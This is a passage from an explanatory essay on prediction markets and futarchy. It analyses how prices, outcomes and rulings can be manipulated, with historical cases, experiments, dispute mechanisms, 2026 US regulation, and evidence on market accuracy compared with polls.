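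Now suppose the law includes a tax break worth $10 million to the association. If no other trader responds, the sponsor can deter the push only by making b large enough for the expected loss to reach $10 million:

| Push from a fair 0.50 to | Expected loss at b = 100 | b needed for a $10 million loss | Sponsor's largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | $0.50 | 1,990 million | $1,379 million |
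| 0.60 | $2.04 | 490 million | $340 million |
| 0.80 | $22.3 | 45 million | $31 million |

A law may need only a small lead to pass, so the first row is probably the most realistic. The sponsor would have to risk almost $1.4 billion to protect a decision worth $10 million to one lobby.

Other traders can make manipulation far more expensive. Suppose the association has to hold the price near 0.8 for a week, and other traders return it to 0.5 every hour. The association then has to push the price up 168 times. A b of about 267,000 is enough to bring its expected loss to $10 million, and the sponsor risks only $185,000. But the other traders must put up about $21 million in total, and they lose all of it if rents fall.

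### When a correction earns nothing

The refunds in a conditional market weaken this defence. Suppose rents have a 50 per cent chance of falling with the law and a 60 per cent chance without it, and the law passes only if the price with the law is higher than the price without it. The association pushes the price with the law from 0.5 to 0.8. If another trader returns it to 0.5, the law fails and all trades conditional on its passing are refunded, so the association loses nothing and the other trader earns nothing.

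With b = 100, that trader would do better to stop at 0.61. The harmful law would still pass, and the trader could expect to make $19.80. People who care only about money therefore have a reason to leave the price just high enough for the law to pass. Tenants who oppose the law could stop it by pushing the price below 0.60, but they would only get a refund, not a profit.

The incentives are reversed when someone tries to block a good law. If rents have a 70 per cent chance of falling with the law, an opponent can push the law's price down to 0.5 and pay nothing if the law fails. But anyone who restores the price to 0.7 gets the law passed and can expect to earn $8.2 at the opponent's expense. Counting only bets on laws decided by lot would reward corrections in both cases, but would again need a much larger b.

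### The manipulator as a subsidy

Hanson responds to fears about manipulation by arguing that a manipulator gives other people a reason to trade. With b = 100, if someone pushes a fair price of 0.5 up to 0.8, whoever reverses the move can expect a profit of $22.3 if the bets count. That is slightly more than the $19.3 a trader expected from a day's research in the earlier example, where the judge always rules.

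*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a manipulator who wants the price to be close to a target that other traders are unsure of. The average target has no effect on prices. If traders expect the association to add ten points, for example, they can allow for that when they trade. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because informed trading becomes more profitable and more people become informed.

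The argument holds only if some traders know that manipulation is likely and have enough money and time to respond before the decision. Suppose they see the price jump from 0.5 to 0.8 and think the buyer is equally likely to be a manipulator or someone who knows that 0.8 is right. Their best estimate is then 0.65, so they reverse only half of the push and expect to earn $6.1. If the push comes a minute before the market closes, they may not have time to reverse any of it.

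### Laboratory markets

Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) tested manipulation in a laboratory market for an asset with three possible values. The experimenters ruled out one wrong value for half the traders and the other wrong value for the rest, so together the traders had enough information to identify the right one. In some sessions, the experimenters also gave some traders a reason to distort the price. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) reports that these manipulators did not make the prices less accurate as forecasts.

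*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008) added observers who saw only the prices and had to forecast the asset's value. Some traders wanted the observers to make particular forecasts and tried to manipulate prices to that end. The researchers found no evidence that this made the forecasts less accurate.

However, people may stop using good prices if they suspect manipulation. In the experiments reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), managers underused the information in prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion led to worse decisions even when nobody had manipulated anything. This is a problem for the subsidy argument, because the suspicion that encourages traders to correct a price may also lead a legislature to ignore it. An automatic rule for passing laws would avoid this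 problem, but only as long as legislators were willing to keep it.

### How long a push lasts

Rhode and Strumpf report an experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential election. One of them made 11 planned trades, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to back. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2 per cent of the market's total volume. He traded late in the evening, when few people were watching, so that the false prices would be more likely to last.

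Within half an hour, his trades had raised the prices of the contracts he was pushing up by an average of 4 per cent. Half of this increase disappeared within two hours and the rest within twelve. Larger effects later in the campaign took about a day to disappear. He also traded in two related markets at once, one on the winner and one on the vote share, as someone with real inside information might have done. Those effects also disappeared in about a day. When he traded in only one of the two markets, the price in the other barely moved, which suggests that other traders did not mistake his trades for news.

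A more recent experiment found much slower corrections. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, used 817 markets on Manifold, a platform where users bet with its own currency and could then donate their winnings to charity. They randomly chose whether to push each price up by five percentage points, push it down by five, or leave it alone. They excluded markets where this would have cost more than about $2. The pushes created a gap of ten points between the average prices in the "up" and "down" groups, which then shrank slowly:

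| Time after the bets | Remaining gap | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The two experiments may have had different results because more people were paying attention to the Iowa markets. Iowa's presidential markets had about 1,000 active traders, who could also consult polls. The Manifold markets averaged 27 traders each. In Manifold markets with at least the median number of traders, traders corrected 33 per cent of the gap in a week, compared with 17 per cent in the others. They corrected 47 per cent when the question was also on Metaculus and 23 per cent when it wasn't, although that difference could be due to chance. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these features at random, so the features may not have caused the faster corrections.

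Weak incentives don't seem to explain the result. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. They pushed prices by four points, at an average cost of $15.72, and could still see an effect six days later. Prices may have corrected faster than in the original experiment, but the sample was too small to be certain.

Slow corrections would be a problem for Hanson's two-week rule, which in the earlier example required a lead of two points. If a five-point push faded as slowly as the ones on Manifold, about 3.5 points would remain after two weeks. A single trade could then pass a bill that had no effect on welfare. Rasooly and Rozzi think a determined manipulator could do better by trading repeatedly and varying the size of the bets.

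### Large traders in election markets

On 15 October 2004, a single trader's sales on the exchange TradeSports drove the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in three minutes. According to Rhode and Strumpf, the effect was no longer statistically detectable three minutes after the sales ended. The trader had put up about $20,000 and got widespread press coverage, while a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* would have cost $200,000. If the trader wanted publicity, the attack succeeded even though the price recovered.

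Rhode and Strumpf also studied newspaper accusations of manipulation in New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944. In presidential races, the price of the Democratic candidate jumped by about 12 points around the time of an alleged Democratic attack, then fell sharply two days later. When they included races for governor and mayor, the price was still above its earlier range after five days, and they suggest that the effects of manipulation lasted longer in local races. They had only 19 accusations of deliberate price manipulation, and genuine news may explain some of the movements. Still, the result fits the Manifold evidence that prices are easier to distort when fewer people are interested.

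In 2012, an unidentified trader on the exchange Intrade lost $6.9 million betting that Mitt Romney would beat Barack Obama. *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) found that the trader placed more than a third of all bets on Romney to win. The trader's large standing orders kept Intrade's prices nearly still for several hours on election day, while prices on Betfair, another exchange, moved sharply. The trader removed the orders just as voting ended in Colorado, and Intrade's price immediately moved to match Betfair's.

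Rothschild and Sethi think the trader may have wanted to help Romney's fundraising and turnout, but they can't rule out other motives. In another version of the study, they call the manipulation "modestly successful" but say the market's forecasts were still very accurate. The $6.9 million was a large subsidy for people who bet on Obama, and the most profitable account on Intrade made $867,000, but those bettors didn't correct the price during the hours that mattered most to a campaign. A law whose passage depended on the price at a fixed moment could be vulnerable to the same tactic.

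A large bet isn't proof of manipulation. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) mentions a French trader whose $45 million bet on Donald Trump in 2024 temporarily raised Trump's price on Polymarket. Someone who sincerely thought Trump was underrated might have placed the same bet, and Trump won. In the paper's simulated markets, a biased trader moved prices in proportion to their share of the money, and the distortion lasted longer when other traders followed the price and were slow to learn.

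Limits on how much each person can bet would have stopped the Romney trader, unless he could open more accounts, but they would also have limited the people betting against him. PredictIt, which had an $850 limit, was less accurate in 2024 than exchanges without one, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026). In the last month before the election, it gave Trump an average chance of 53 per cent, compared with 57 to 60 per cent on the other exchanges. The study suggests that traders motivated mainly by profit couldn't hold enough contracts to set the price because of the limit. However, this was only one election, and because Trump won, any exchange that gave him a higher chance would have looked more accurate.

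Publicity is now another reason to manipulate prices. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) examined 44,976 price movements of at least five points that followed heavy one-sided trading. News articles cited the markets about 33 per cent more often in the following days, though the same events may have caused both the trading and the coverage. Dividing the trading needed for a five-point move by the chance of a citation gives about $0.7 million to $1.0 million in trading per citation, though a manipulator could lose much less than that. A lobby could presumably afford this to get a price into the news, and might pay more to move a price that decides a law.

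### A market on one clause

Suppose a housing bill contains a clause that exempts office conversions from a building levy, and the exemption is worth $10 million to a few property owners. If the legislature opened a separate market on the clause, traders could easily guess who might want to raise the price. They could allow for some of the distortion, as in Hanson and Oprea's model, but would struggle to tell how large it was. A false price would be harder to recognise than in a presidential election market, because a single clause would probably have no polls or competing markets for comparison.

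The small reward for correcting the price would be a bigger problem. With b = 100, a trader needs only $47 to reverse a push from 0.5 to 0.8, but the expected profit of $22.3 is poor pay for reading a clause and working out its effects. In a conditional market, the trader loses even that profit if the correction makes the clause fail. AI traders might do the work for less, but they could leave much of the distortion in place if they treat price rises as evidence. Raising b would make the work more profitable, but everyone who opposed the owners would need more capital.

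The legislature could give traders time by finalizing the text several weeks before the decision. The owners could still wait until the last minute to push the price. A random closing time would make this harder, but it could bring back the bias that Dynomight found with the bent coins. Betting on the whole bill would attract more traders, but the clause could then pass because the rest of the bill was good.

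## Changing the outcome or the ruling

Outcome manipulation means changing the result that decides whether a bet pays. For example, a contract might pay $1 if official figures show rents falling within three years of a housing law. A landlord with thousands of flats could change the event by cutting rents for a few months. Someone at the statistical office could change the measurement by leaving expensive districts out of the survey. If the contract's wording is vague, a resolver could change the ruling by deciding that a fall of 0.1 per cent doesn't count.

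A trader who only pushes a price usually loses money on the bets and hopes to gain elsewhere, but one who changes the outcome can profit from the bets themselves. Suppose someone buys 100,000 contracts at an average of 30 cents. They cost $30,000 and pay $100,000 if the event happens, so the buyer profits if forcing the event costs less than $70,000. If the buyer can only raise the chance from 30 to 50 per cent, the bets still gain $20,000 on average. The possible profit depends on how much other people will bet, so it can be profitable to cause an event that is otherwise unimportant.

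### Why unlikely events pay best

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, points out that prediction markets pay the highest returns to people who cause rare events. If contracts on an event trade at 1 cent, a buyer who makes it happen gets back $100 for each dollar spent, while a buyer of the opposite contracts, at 99 cents, who prevents it gets back about $1.01. With Hanson's market maker at b = 100, someone certain to cause this event could earn up to $461, while someone certain to prevent it could earn up to $1. Demski thinks this is dangerous in a futarchy because surprising acts of destruction are easier to commit than surprising acts of creation.

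He considers three definitions of an even-handed market, all of which ignore how hard the event is to cause or prevent:

- Making the event slightly more likely earns the same return as making it slightly less likely.
- Making the event certain earns the same return as making it impossible, so an assassin has no more incentive than a bodyguard.
- Adding a given amount to the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], is worth as much as subtracting it. Doubling the odds of an event may be about as hard as halving them.

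Demski meets the first definition by making buyers of the cheaper side lock up a deposit, which they get back whatever happens. At a price p below 0.5, the deposit is 1 − 2p. Buying a 10-cent contract then ties up 90 cents, as much as the opposite contract costs. A trader on either side therefore earns 1 cent per 90 cents tied up by moving the probability one point in their favor. But because the deposit is certain to be returned, outside lenders would supply it for a small fee, which would undo the scheme.

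To meet the second definition, he also lets buyers of the 90-cent side borrow 80 cents, so they put up only 10. A trader who causes the event now gains 90 cents on 90, and one who prevents it gains 10 cents on 10. Each doubles their money, whatever the price. The loans come out of the other side's deposits, so those deposits are no longer safe, and outside lenders would be warier. Demski had not worked out whether any market could meet the third definition.

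Both schemes change the return on each dollar but not the profit on each contract. Someone who forces the event in the earlier example still makes $70,000 on 100,000 contracts, but must put up $70,000 instead of $30,000. A saboteur with only $30,000 could buy about 43,000 contracts and gain $30,000. The schemes restrain poor saboteurs more than rich ones, and also lower the return for honest traders who foresee an unlikely event.

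### People who control the event, or know about it

Some events are easy to cause. *How Prediction Markets Are Shaping Real-World Events and Eroding Public Trust* (2026), an article from the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank that wants tighter rules, describes an earnings call in October 2025. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, mentioned the bets on what he would say and then recited a list of words, which won money for some traders.

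More of the known cases involve people who knew what would happen. Federal prosecutors have charged an American soldier who allegedly made more than $400,000 by using military secrets to bet on the capture of Nicolás Maduro, and a Google employee who allegedly made more than $1.2 million by betting on the company's list of 2025's top searches. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives, has brought civil cases against both. According to ReadWrite's *Polymarket lawsuit challenges Bitcoin market resolution rules*, those cases are still pending and the allegations have not been proved in court. The Roosevelt Institute also lists a White House teleprompter operator who profited from bets on Donald Trump's speeches, and an employee whom OpenAI fired for betting on markets related to the company.

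Trading on a secret makes the price more accurate without changing the outcome, but people who know a secret can often also influence the event. A teleprompter operator who knows which words are in a speech may be able to add one. A reader of Astral Codex Ten thought it unlikely that anyone captured Maduro to win a bet, but worried that $400,000 might be enough to change some defence officials' advice.

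Another reader replied that traders would allow for this, leaving less for the insider to win. They probably would, but that would distort the forecast. Suppose a minister with a 10 per cent chance of announcing a rent freeze can secretly buy 1,000 contracts that each pay $1 if he announces it. If the announcement would do $400 worth of damage to his career, buying and then announcing is profitable at any price below 60 cents. Traders who know this will bid the price up towards 60 cents, and it will no longer show how likely he would have been to announce the freeze if nobody had been betting.

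Suspicion can also do harm, even when nobody has cheated. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, once ended a briefing just before it reached a length that people had bet on. A theory that she did it on purpose spread widely, though later investigations largely debunked it.

### Maps, sensors and a five-minute bet

It can be much easier to change a measurement than the thing it measures. Polymarket relied on a map from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, to settle more than $1.3 million in bets on when Russia would capture the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad. Just before the market resolved, an institute staff member allegedly changed the map to suggest that Russia had taken the city. French authorities are investigating whether someone tampered with weather sensors to help a trader win $21,398 on a $119 bet.

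Traders can also pressure whoever reports the facts. In *How Markets Price Reality*, Goodell Ugalde recounts that the Israeli journalist Emanuel Fabian published what he considered a minor update about a missile strike near Jerusalem, then learned that a Polymarket wager of more than $23 million depended on it. Users who had lost money threatened him to make him change his report. He refused, but he worried that other journalists might give in.

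The best evidence of large-scale manipulation comes from Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, which pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of five minutes than at the start. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) compares trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the contract's launch on 12 February 2026. After the launch, net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each round rose by about 50 per cent. The increase was nearly four times as large when the bet was close to even, which is when a small price change is most likely to alter the outcome. Prices then partly reversed within ten seconds, as one would expect if traders had pushed the price rather than responded to news.

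Dai and colleagues classed about 1,600 rounds over two months as manipulated because they had unusually heavy late trading. A side with a market probability of at least 90 per cent just before the end lost 1 per cent of the time in normal rounds, but 34 per cent of the time in manipulated rounds when the push went against it. Of about 243,000 accounts, 821 made $8.2 million in the manipulated rounds and broke even in the others, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The 821 accounts are suspects because of their profits, and there is no direct evidence of intent, so some may just have been lucky.

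In August 2026, Polymarket began using an average price to settle these bets, and from 14 August the average covered the last 60 seconds. A ten-second push now moves the settlement price only a sixth as far. Dai and colleagues applied their method again to the 79 days before the change and found 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in manipulated rounds. In the 79 days after it, the same accounts made $8,000. Accounts picked for their past winnings would probably have done worse anyway, but that doesn't explain why the bursts of late trading also largely disappeared.

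### Rulings by token vote

Polymarket sends many disputes to UMA, a blockchain system in which holders of a digital token vote on the answer. Whoever proposes an outcome must put up a deposit. Traders challenge about 1.5 per cent of proposals, according to Kota. The token holders then vote over two to four days, with their votes hidden until the end, and those who vote for the wrong answer lose part of their stake. But because the vote itself determines which answer counts as wrong, a group with enough tokens to win can rule falsely without a penalty, while the honest minority loses part of its stake.

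The designers intended buying control of a vote to cost more than an attacker could win from the bets. This doesn't deter people who already have enough tokens. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on blockchain prediction markets, reports that the five largest accounts held 45.6 per cent of UMA's votes and the largest 13 held more than 65 per cent, enough to pass a ruling. Other voters may be afraid to oppose a large holder who has made their position known. *SoK* gives the example of a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to Trump's minerals deal before April 2025. If successful attacks lower the token's price, the next attack becomes cheaper.

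Many disputes are about what a word means. Traders bet more than $200 million on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and UMA's voters ruled that this was not a suit. Losing traders complained that a few people controlled the vote, but UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied that anyone had manipulated it. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) counted 558 disputed events on Polymarket up to October 2025, with $972 million in trading. The suit market accounts for more than a fifth of that amount.

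Better drafting may prevent fewer disputes than one would hope. Wen and colleagues asked AI models to predict from the rules alone which contracts traders would later dispute. The best model was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes arise mostly from later events and conflicting reports, though the models may also have missed ambiguities that a lawyer would notice. With web access, the best model agreed with 90 per cent of UMA's final rulings, but this agreement doesn't show that the rulings were correct.

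A larger dispute began on 14 June 2026, when Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending hostilities. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported the next day that traders were arguing about whether the deal was "permanent". Polymarket eventually paid out on "yes". According to NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт*, people had bet almost $480 million on a permanent agreement. Losing traders object that the memorandum only committed the two countries to 60 days of talks on a final deal. One calculated that seven holders had more than half the votes in a dispute with 565 participants. At least three accounts had both bet on "yes" and voted for it, which UMA allows. They may not have changed the result, but the same rule would let a large holder decide their own bet.

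The platform can affect a ruling too. Two traders are suing Polymarket over a contract on whether the company Strategy would sell any Bitcoin by 31 May 2026. Strategy later disclosed that it had sold 32 Bitcoin in that period. The traders claim that Polymarket then added a clarification requiring public confirmation by the deadline and settled the market as "no".

The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reports that Polymarket's new system can also take results from Chainlink, which supplies outside data to blockchains, and from other sources. This should help settle markets on prices and sports scores, but no data feed can determine whether a peace is permanent or a law is good.

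### A statistic, a judge and a poll

With a fixed value function, the statistical office is an obvious target for manipulation. Suppose traders hold 5 million contracts that pay $1 if rents fall, and rents have actually fallen by 0.1 per cent. An official who revises the figure by 0.2 points turns the fall into a rise and moves $5 million from one group of traders to the other. If each contract instead paid 50 cents plus 1 cent for every 0.1 points by which rents fell, the same revision would move only $100,000. Hanson's GDP+ contracts reduce the incentive in this way because they pay in proportion to the score. However, ministers who want their law to look successful have a reason to pressure the office even if they hold no bets.

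A broad measure also makes the outcome expensive to change, because hardly anyone could afford to raise or lower a whole country's welfare to win a bet. Outcomes are cheaper to change under the narrower measures that Hanson suggests for small decisions. If 100,000 contracts each pay $1 if a new stadium makes a profit, and the stadium is about to fall $20,000 short, a trader who holds them all can buy $20,000 of tickets and collect $100,000.

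If a judge settles the bets, rare reviews make a bribe more valuable. If the sponsor raises b from 100 to 1,000 because the judge rules only one time in ten, a trader who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8 has $1,386 riding on each verdict instead of $139. A bribe paid after a law has passed can still change who wins the bets, so Abramowicz's point that it would then be too late to bribe the judge holds only for the law itself. If traders expect the bribe, their forecast of a favourable verdict may also help the law pass.

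Polls have a different weakness, because respondents may have bet on the result. If 5 per cent of respondents have bet on a law's approval, and all of them say they approve when only 40 per cent really do, the poll overstates approval by 3 points. Lies by people who bet the other way would offset some of this.

It may be simpler to change what everyone else thinks. If a contract pays $1 times the share of people who approve, a trader with 10 million contracts gains $100,000 for each extra percentage point. A campaign that costs $60,000 a point would make a profit, and unlike a bribe it would probably be legal. Persuasion tends to wear off, as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, so the trader would want to run the campaign just before the poll. A long delay before the poll wouldn't make that harder if the date were published, but choosing the date at random and keeping it secret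 would.

### Limits, bans and random panels

Limits on bets reduce the reward for causing an event. Under PredictIt's former limit of $850, a trader could buy about 2,800 contracts at 30 cents and make about $2,000 by forcing the event, instead of $70,000. But a trader with 36 accounts in different names could still make $70,000, and $2,000 is enough of an incentive if the trader only has to say a word to cause the event. Limits also keep out honest traders who could improve the price.

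Banning insiders from trading excludes people who might change the result, but it also keeps much of what they know out of the price. This is awkward for futarchy, because Hanson wants insiders to trade so that prices reflect their information before anyone makes a decision. A compromise would ban only people who can affect the payout, such as statisticians, judges and officials who carry out the law. Others with inside knowledge could trade under their own names, as Hanson suggests for chief executives. But soldiers on a secret mission should not trade at all, because a sudden price rise could warn the enemy.

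Averaging worked well against the Bitcoin traders, and a market on rents could use the average over a whole year instead of one month's figure. To change the outcome, a landlord would then have to keep rents low for much longer. Averaging doesn't help if the statistical office uses a biased method all year.

To protect the ruling, *SoK* favours secret ballots, panels that include only some of the voters, and larger panels on appeal. Suppose a briber controls 30 per cent of the possible judges. A random panel of five has a 16 per cent chance of containing a bribed majority, and a panel of 25 has less than a 2 per cent chance. But if the briber controls 55 per cent, the larger panel raises the chance from 59 to 69 per cent. Random selection works only if no group has a majority, and drawing judges in proportion to their tokens would leave UMA's largest holders with most of their power.

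UMA hides votes during voting to prevent people from copying each other, but reveals them at the end, so a briber can check that a judge has obeyed before paying. Keeping the votes secret permanently would make bribery riskier for the briber.

### Paying judges who may hold bets

Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, assume that some judges will have bets on the result, and try to pay them enough to vote honestly anyway. Each contract pays the share of judges who vote "yes". With ten judges, one vote moves the payout by 10 cents, whereas under majority rule a single vote could move it by a dollar. The organiser also pairs each judge with another at random and pays the judge

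- k(1 − c) if both vote "yes"
- k·c if both vote "no"
- nothing if they disagree

To set c, the organiser needs two probabilities: the chance that another judge saw grounds for "yes" given that this judge did, and the same chance given that this judge didn't. The organiser sets c halfway between them. The gap between them, δ, is close to 1 for a question like who won a basketball final, and smaller for whether a candidate lied in a debate.

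If the other judges are honest, a false vote lowers a judge's expected payment by kδ/2. A judge who holds n contracts, on a panel of m, can gain n/m on the bets by lying. Honesty is therefore the best choice if

k ≥ 2n/(mδ)

If ten judges each form the right impression of a law 80 per cent of the time, and the law is equally likely to be good or bad, the two chances are 68 and 32 per cent, so c is 0.5 and δ is 0.36. A judge with 1,000 contracts could gain $100 by lying, so k must be at least $556. Agreement then pays $278, and the judge expects $189 for an honest vote and $89 for a false one. The panel costs about $1,890. Adding judges doesn't change the total, because each has less influence and needs less pay.

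Freeman and colleagues would raise the money from trading fees. They find that a fee of about 4 per cent is enough, even in a severe worst case, if the question is perfectly clear and no judge stakes more than a thousandth of all the money at risk. With a δ of 0.36, their formula gives a fee of nearly 8 per cent. They recommend assigning judges to a market only after trading has ended, so that nobody can place large bets on a question they know they will decide.

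As with other kinds of peer prediction, the judges can do better by colluding. If all ten vote "yes" without looking at the evidence, each gets $278 instead of the $189 they could expect from voting honestly. The payments deter judges from voting to profit from their own bets, but not from taking bribes from other traders. A trader with 100,000 contracts gains $10,000 from every vote that changes, and could offer each judge $200 for a dishonest vote that would lose the judge $100. To prevent that, the organiser would have to pay the panel about $189,000, or keep the votes secret so that the trader couldn't tell who had taken the money and voted honestly.

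### American rules at the end of 2026

Exchanges under CFTC supervision may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and Dai and colleagues argue that very short bets on asset prices raise the concern behind this standard. Enforcement depends heavily on the exchanges. An exchange can list a new contract by self-certifying that it complies, according to National Law Review's *Prediction Markets Overview*. The CFTC can prohibit contracts that involve gaming or illegal activity, or that are otherwise against the public interest, but its regulation doesn't define "gaming".

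On 23 November 2026, the CFTC published a rule on the data that exchanges and brokers must report about many event contracts. It replaces staff letters that had governed reporting since 2017. The commission's chairman, Michael Selig, called those letters "band-aids for unworkable regulations" (quoted in CNA, *CFTC finalises permanent data-reporting rules for event contracts*). Reporting moves to the system for futures from 29 January 2027, and exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). Some requirements start in July 2027 or later (National Law Review, *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule*). Identity data would make it easier to catch insiders and people who use several accounts to evade betting limits, at least on exchanges the rule covers.

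Congress has been slower to act. The Senate has banned senators, staff and officials from betting on prediction markets, and by July 2026 the House was considering a similar ban. Members had also introduced at least 24 bills to restrict the markets, including several aimed at public officials who bet.

States and the federal government disagree about who has authority over prediction markets. Vladeck's *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* reports that Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two co-founders with felonies in late October 2026, a day after the CFTC sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against the company. Federal appeals courts have split two to one on the main legal questions, and by 9 November the Supreme Court had three petitions asking it to step in. These cases are mostly about sports betting, but if the states win, Kalshi may have to satisfy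 dozens of gambling regulators as well as the CFTC.

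## How accurate prediction markets have been

Even a market that nobody manipulates can forecast badly. In 2008, 22 economists asked American regulators to lift restrictions on prediction markets. According to Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Markets Get a Lot Wrong, and One Thing Right* (2026), they cited "mounting evidence" that market prices improved forecasts of elections, printer sales and the weather. Researchers can now study hundreds of millions of trades, but very few concern the effects of a law. Anyone who wants to judge legislation by market prices therefore has to rely on evidence from bets on elections, sport, cryptocurrencies and the weather.

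### Calibration and the Brier score

A market is calibrated if events happen as often as its prices imply. Among contracts trading at 70 cents, for example, about 70 per cent should pay out. The Brier score instead measures how close each forecast came to the result:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a housing law a 70 per cent chance of passing scores 0.09 if it passes and 0.49 if it fails. Someone who says 50 per cent about everything always scores 0.25.

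The two measures can disagree. Suppose ten towns each vote on a housing proposal and five of the proposals pass. Anna gives every proposal a 50 per cent chance. She is perfectly calibrated, but she scores 0.25 and her forecasts don't show which proposals are more likely to pass. Ben gives a 70 per cent chance to the five that pass and 30 per cent to the five that fail. He is badly calibrated, because everything he put at 70 per cent happened, but he gets a better score of 0.09.

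Researchers often split the average score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the penalty for poor calibration, resolution is the credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones, and uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. Anna's score is 0 − 0 + 0.25, and Ben's is 0.09 − 0.25 + 0.25. People who knew Ben's habits could correct his forecasts and bring his score down to zero, but they couldn't improve Anna's this way.

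A Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are, so it means little unless it is compared with the score of other forecasts on the same questions. For elections, prediction markets are usually compared with opinion polls, statistical models built on polls, and averages of many people's unpaid forecasts.

### Markets against polls

The Iowa Electronic Markets have the longest modern record. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared 964 national polls from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with the market's vote-share forecasts at the time of each poll. The market was closer to the final result 74 per cent of the time. Its forecasts made more than 100 days ahead were also significantly more accurate than the polls in every election.

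Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are political markets really superior to polls as election predictors?*, object that a poll records what people want on the day it is taken, while traders forecast what will happen on election day. Suppose a candidate leads by 10 points in a June poll, traders expect a winning margin of 6, and the final margin is 4. The market is off by 2 points and the poll by 6. But if leads of that size have usually halved by November, anyone with a record of past elections could have used the poll to forecast a margin of 5, which is off by only 1.

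Erikson and Wlezien discounted poll leads in a similar way and found that the resulting forecasts beat the Iowa market on both vote shares and the chance of winning. Traders generally expected more change during the campaign than the polls justified, which would keep prices too close to 50 per cent.

Prediction markets may be more useful when traders have no polls to copy. Erikson and Wlezien (2012), in *Markets vs. polls as election predictors*, found that betting prices predicted presidential elections far better before opinion polling existed than afterwards. Perhaps traders then had more to gain from working out public opinion for themselves. If so, markets might also work well for most bills, since nobody publishes a good rival forecast for them. But the earlier elections may just have been easier to predict.

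More recent elections give mixed evidence, as the markets did poorly in the 2022 midterms but looked much better in 2024. *How good are election prediction markets?* (2022), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, listed four possible explanations for the 2022 result. The markets may have been unlucky, or bettors may have overcorrected for the 2020 polls, which had overstated support for the Democrats. Bettors may also have seen too much conservative media, or markets may not really add information.

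### The 2024 election

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, by Harry Crane and Koleman Strumpf, compares five markets with three poll-based models over the last month of the 2024 campaign. This is a fairer test than comparing markets with raw polls, because the models already allow for the way poll leads shrink. Kalshi supplied the data on its own trades. The table gives average daily Brier scores for six of the eight forecasters:

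| Forecaster | Presidency | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin (model) | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| The Economist (model) | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |
| FiveThirtyEight (model) | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |

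The first column is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on a single event. Trump won, so a steady forecast of 57 per cent for him scores 0.185 and a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25. If Harris had won, the same forecasts would have scored 0.325 and 0.25, and the models would have scored better. Even if 57 per cent was exactly right, it would take about 800 independent elections to show with reasonable confidence that it was a better forecast than 50. Thirty days of scores don't help, because they all come from one election, and the battleground states don't count as seven separate tests, since Trump won them all.

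Just before the election, unpaid forecasters on Metaculus and Manifold put Trump's chance at about 50 per cent, and real-money markets put it at about 60. The Astral Codex Ten post *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* argues that the result should barely change anyone's view of which group was right. Its author had been 90 per cent sure that the lower figure was correct. By Bayes' rule, Trump's win reduces that to 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6), or 88 per cent.

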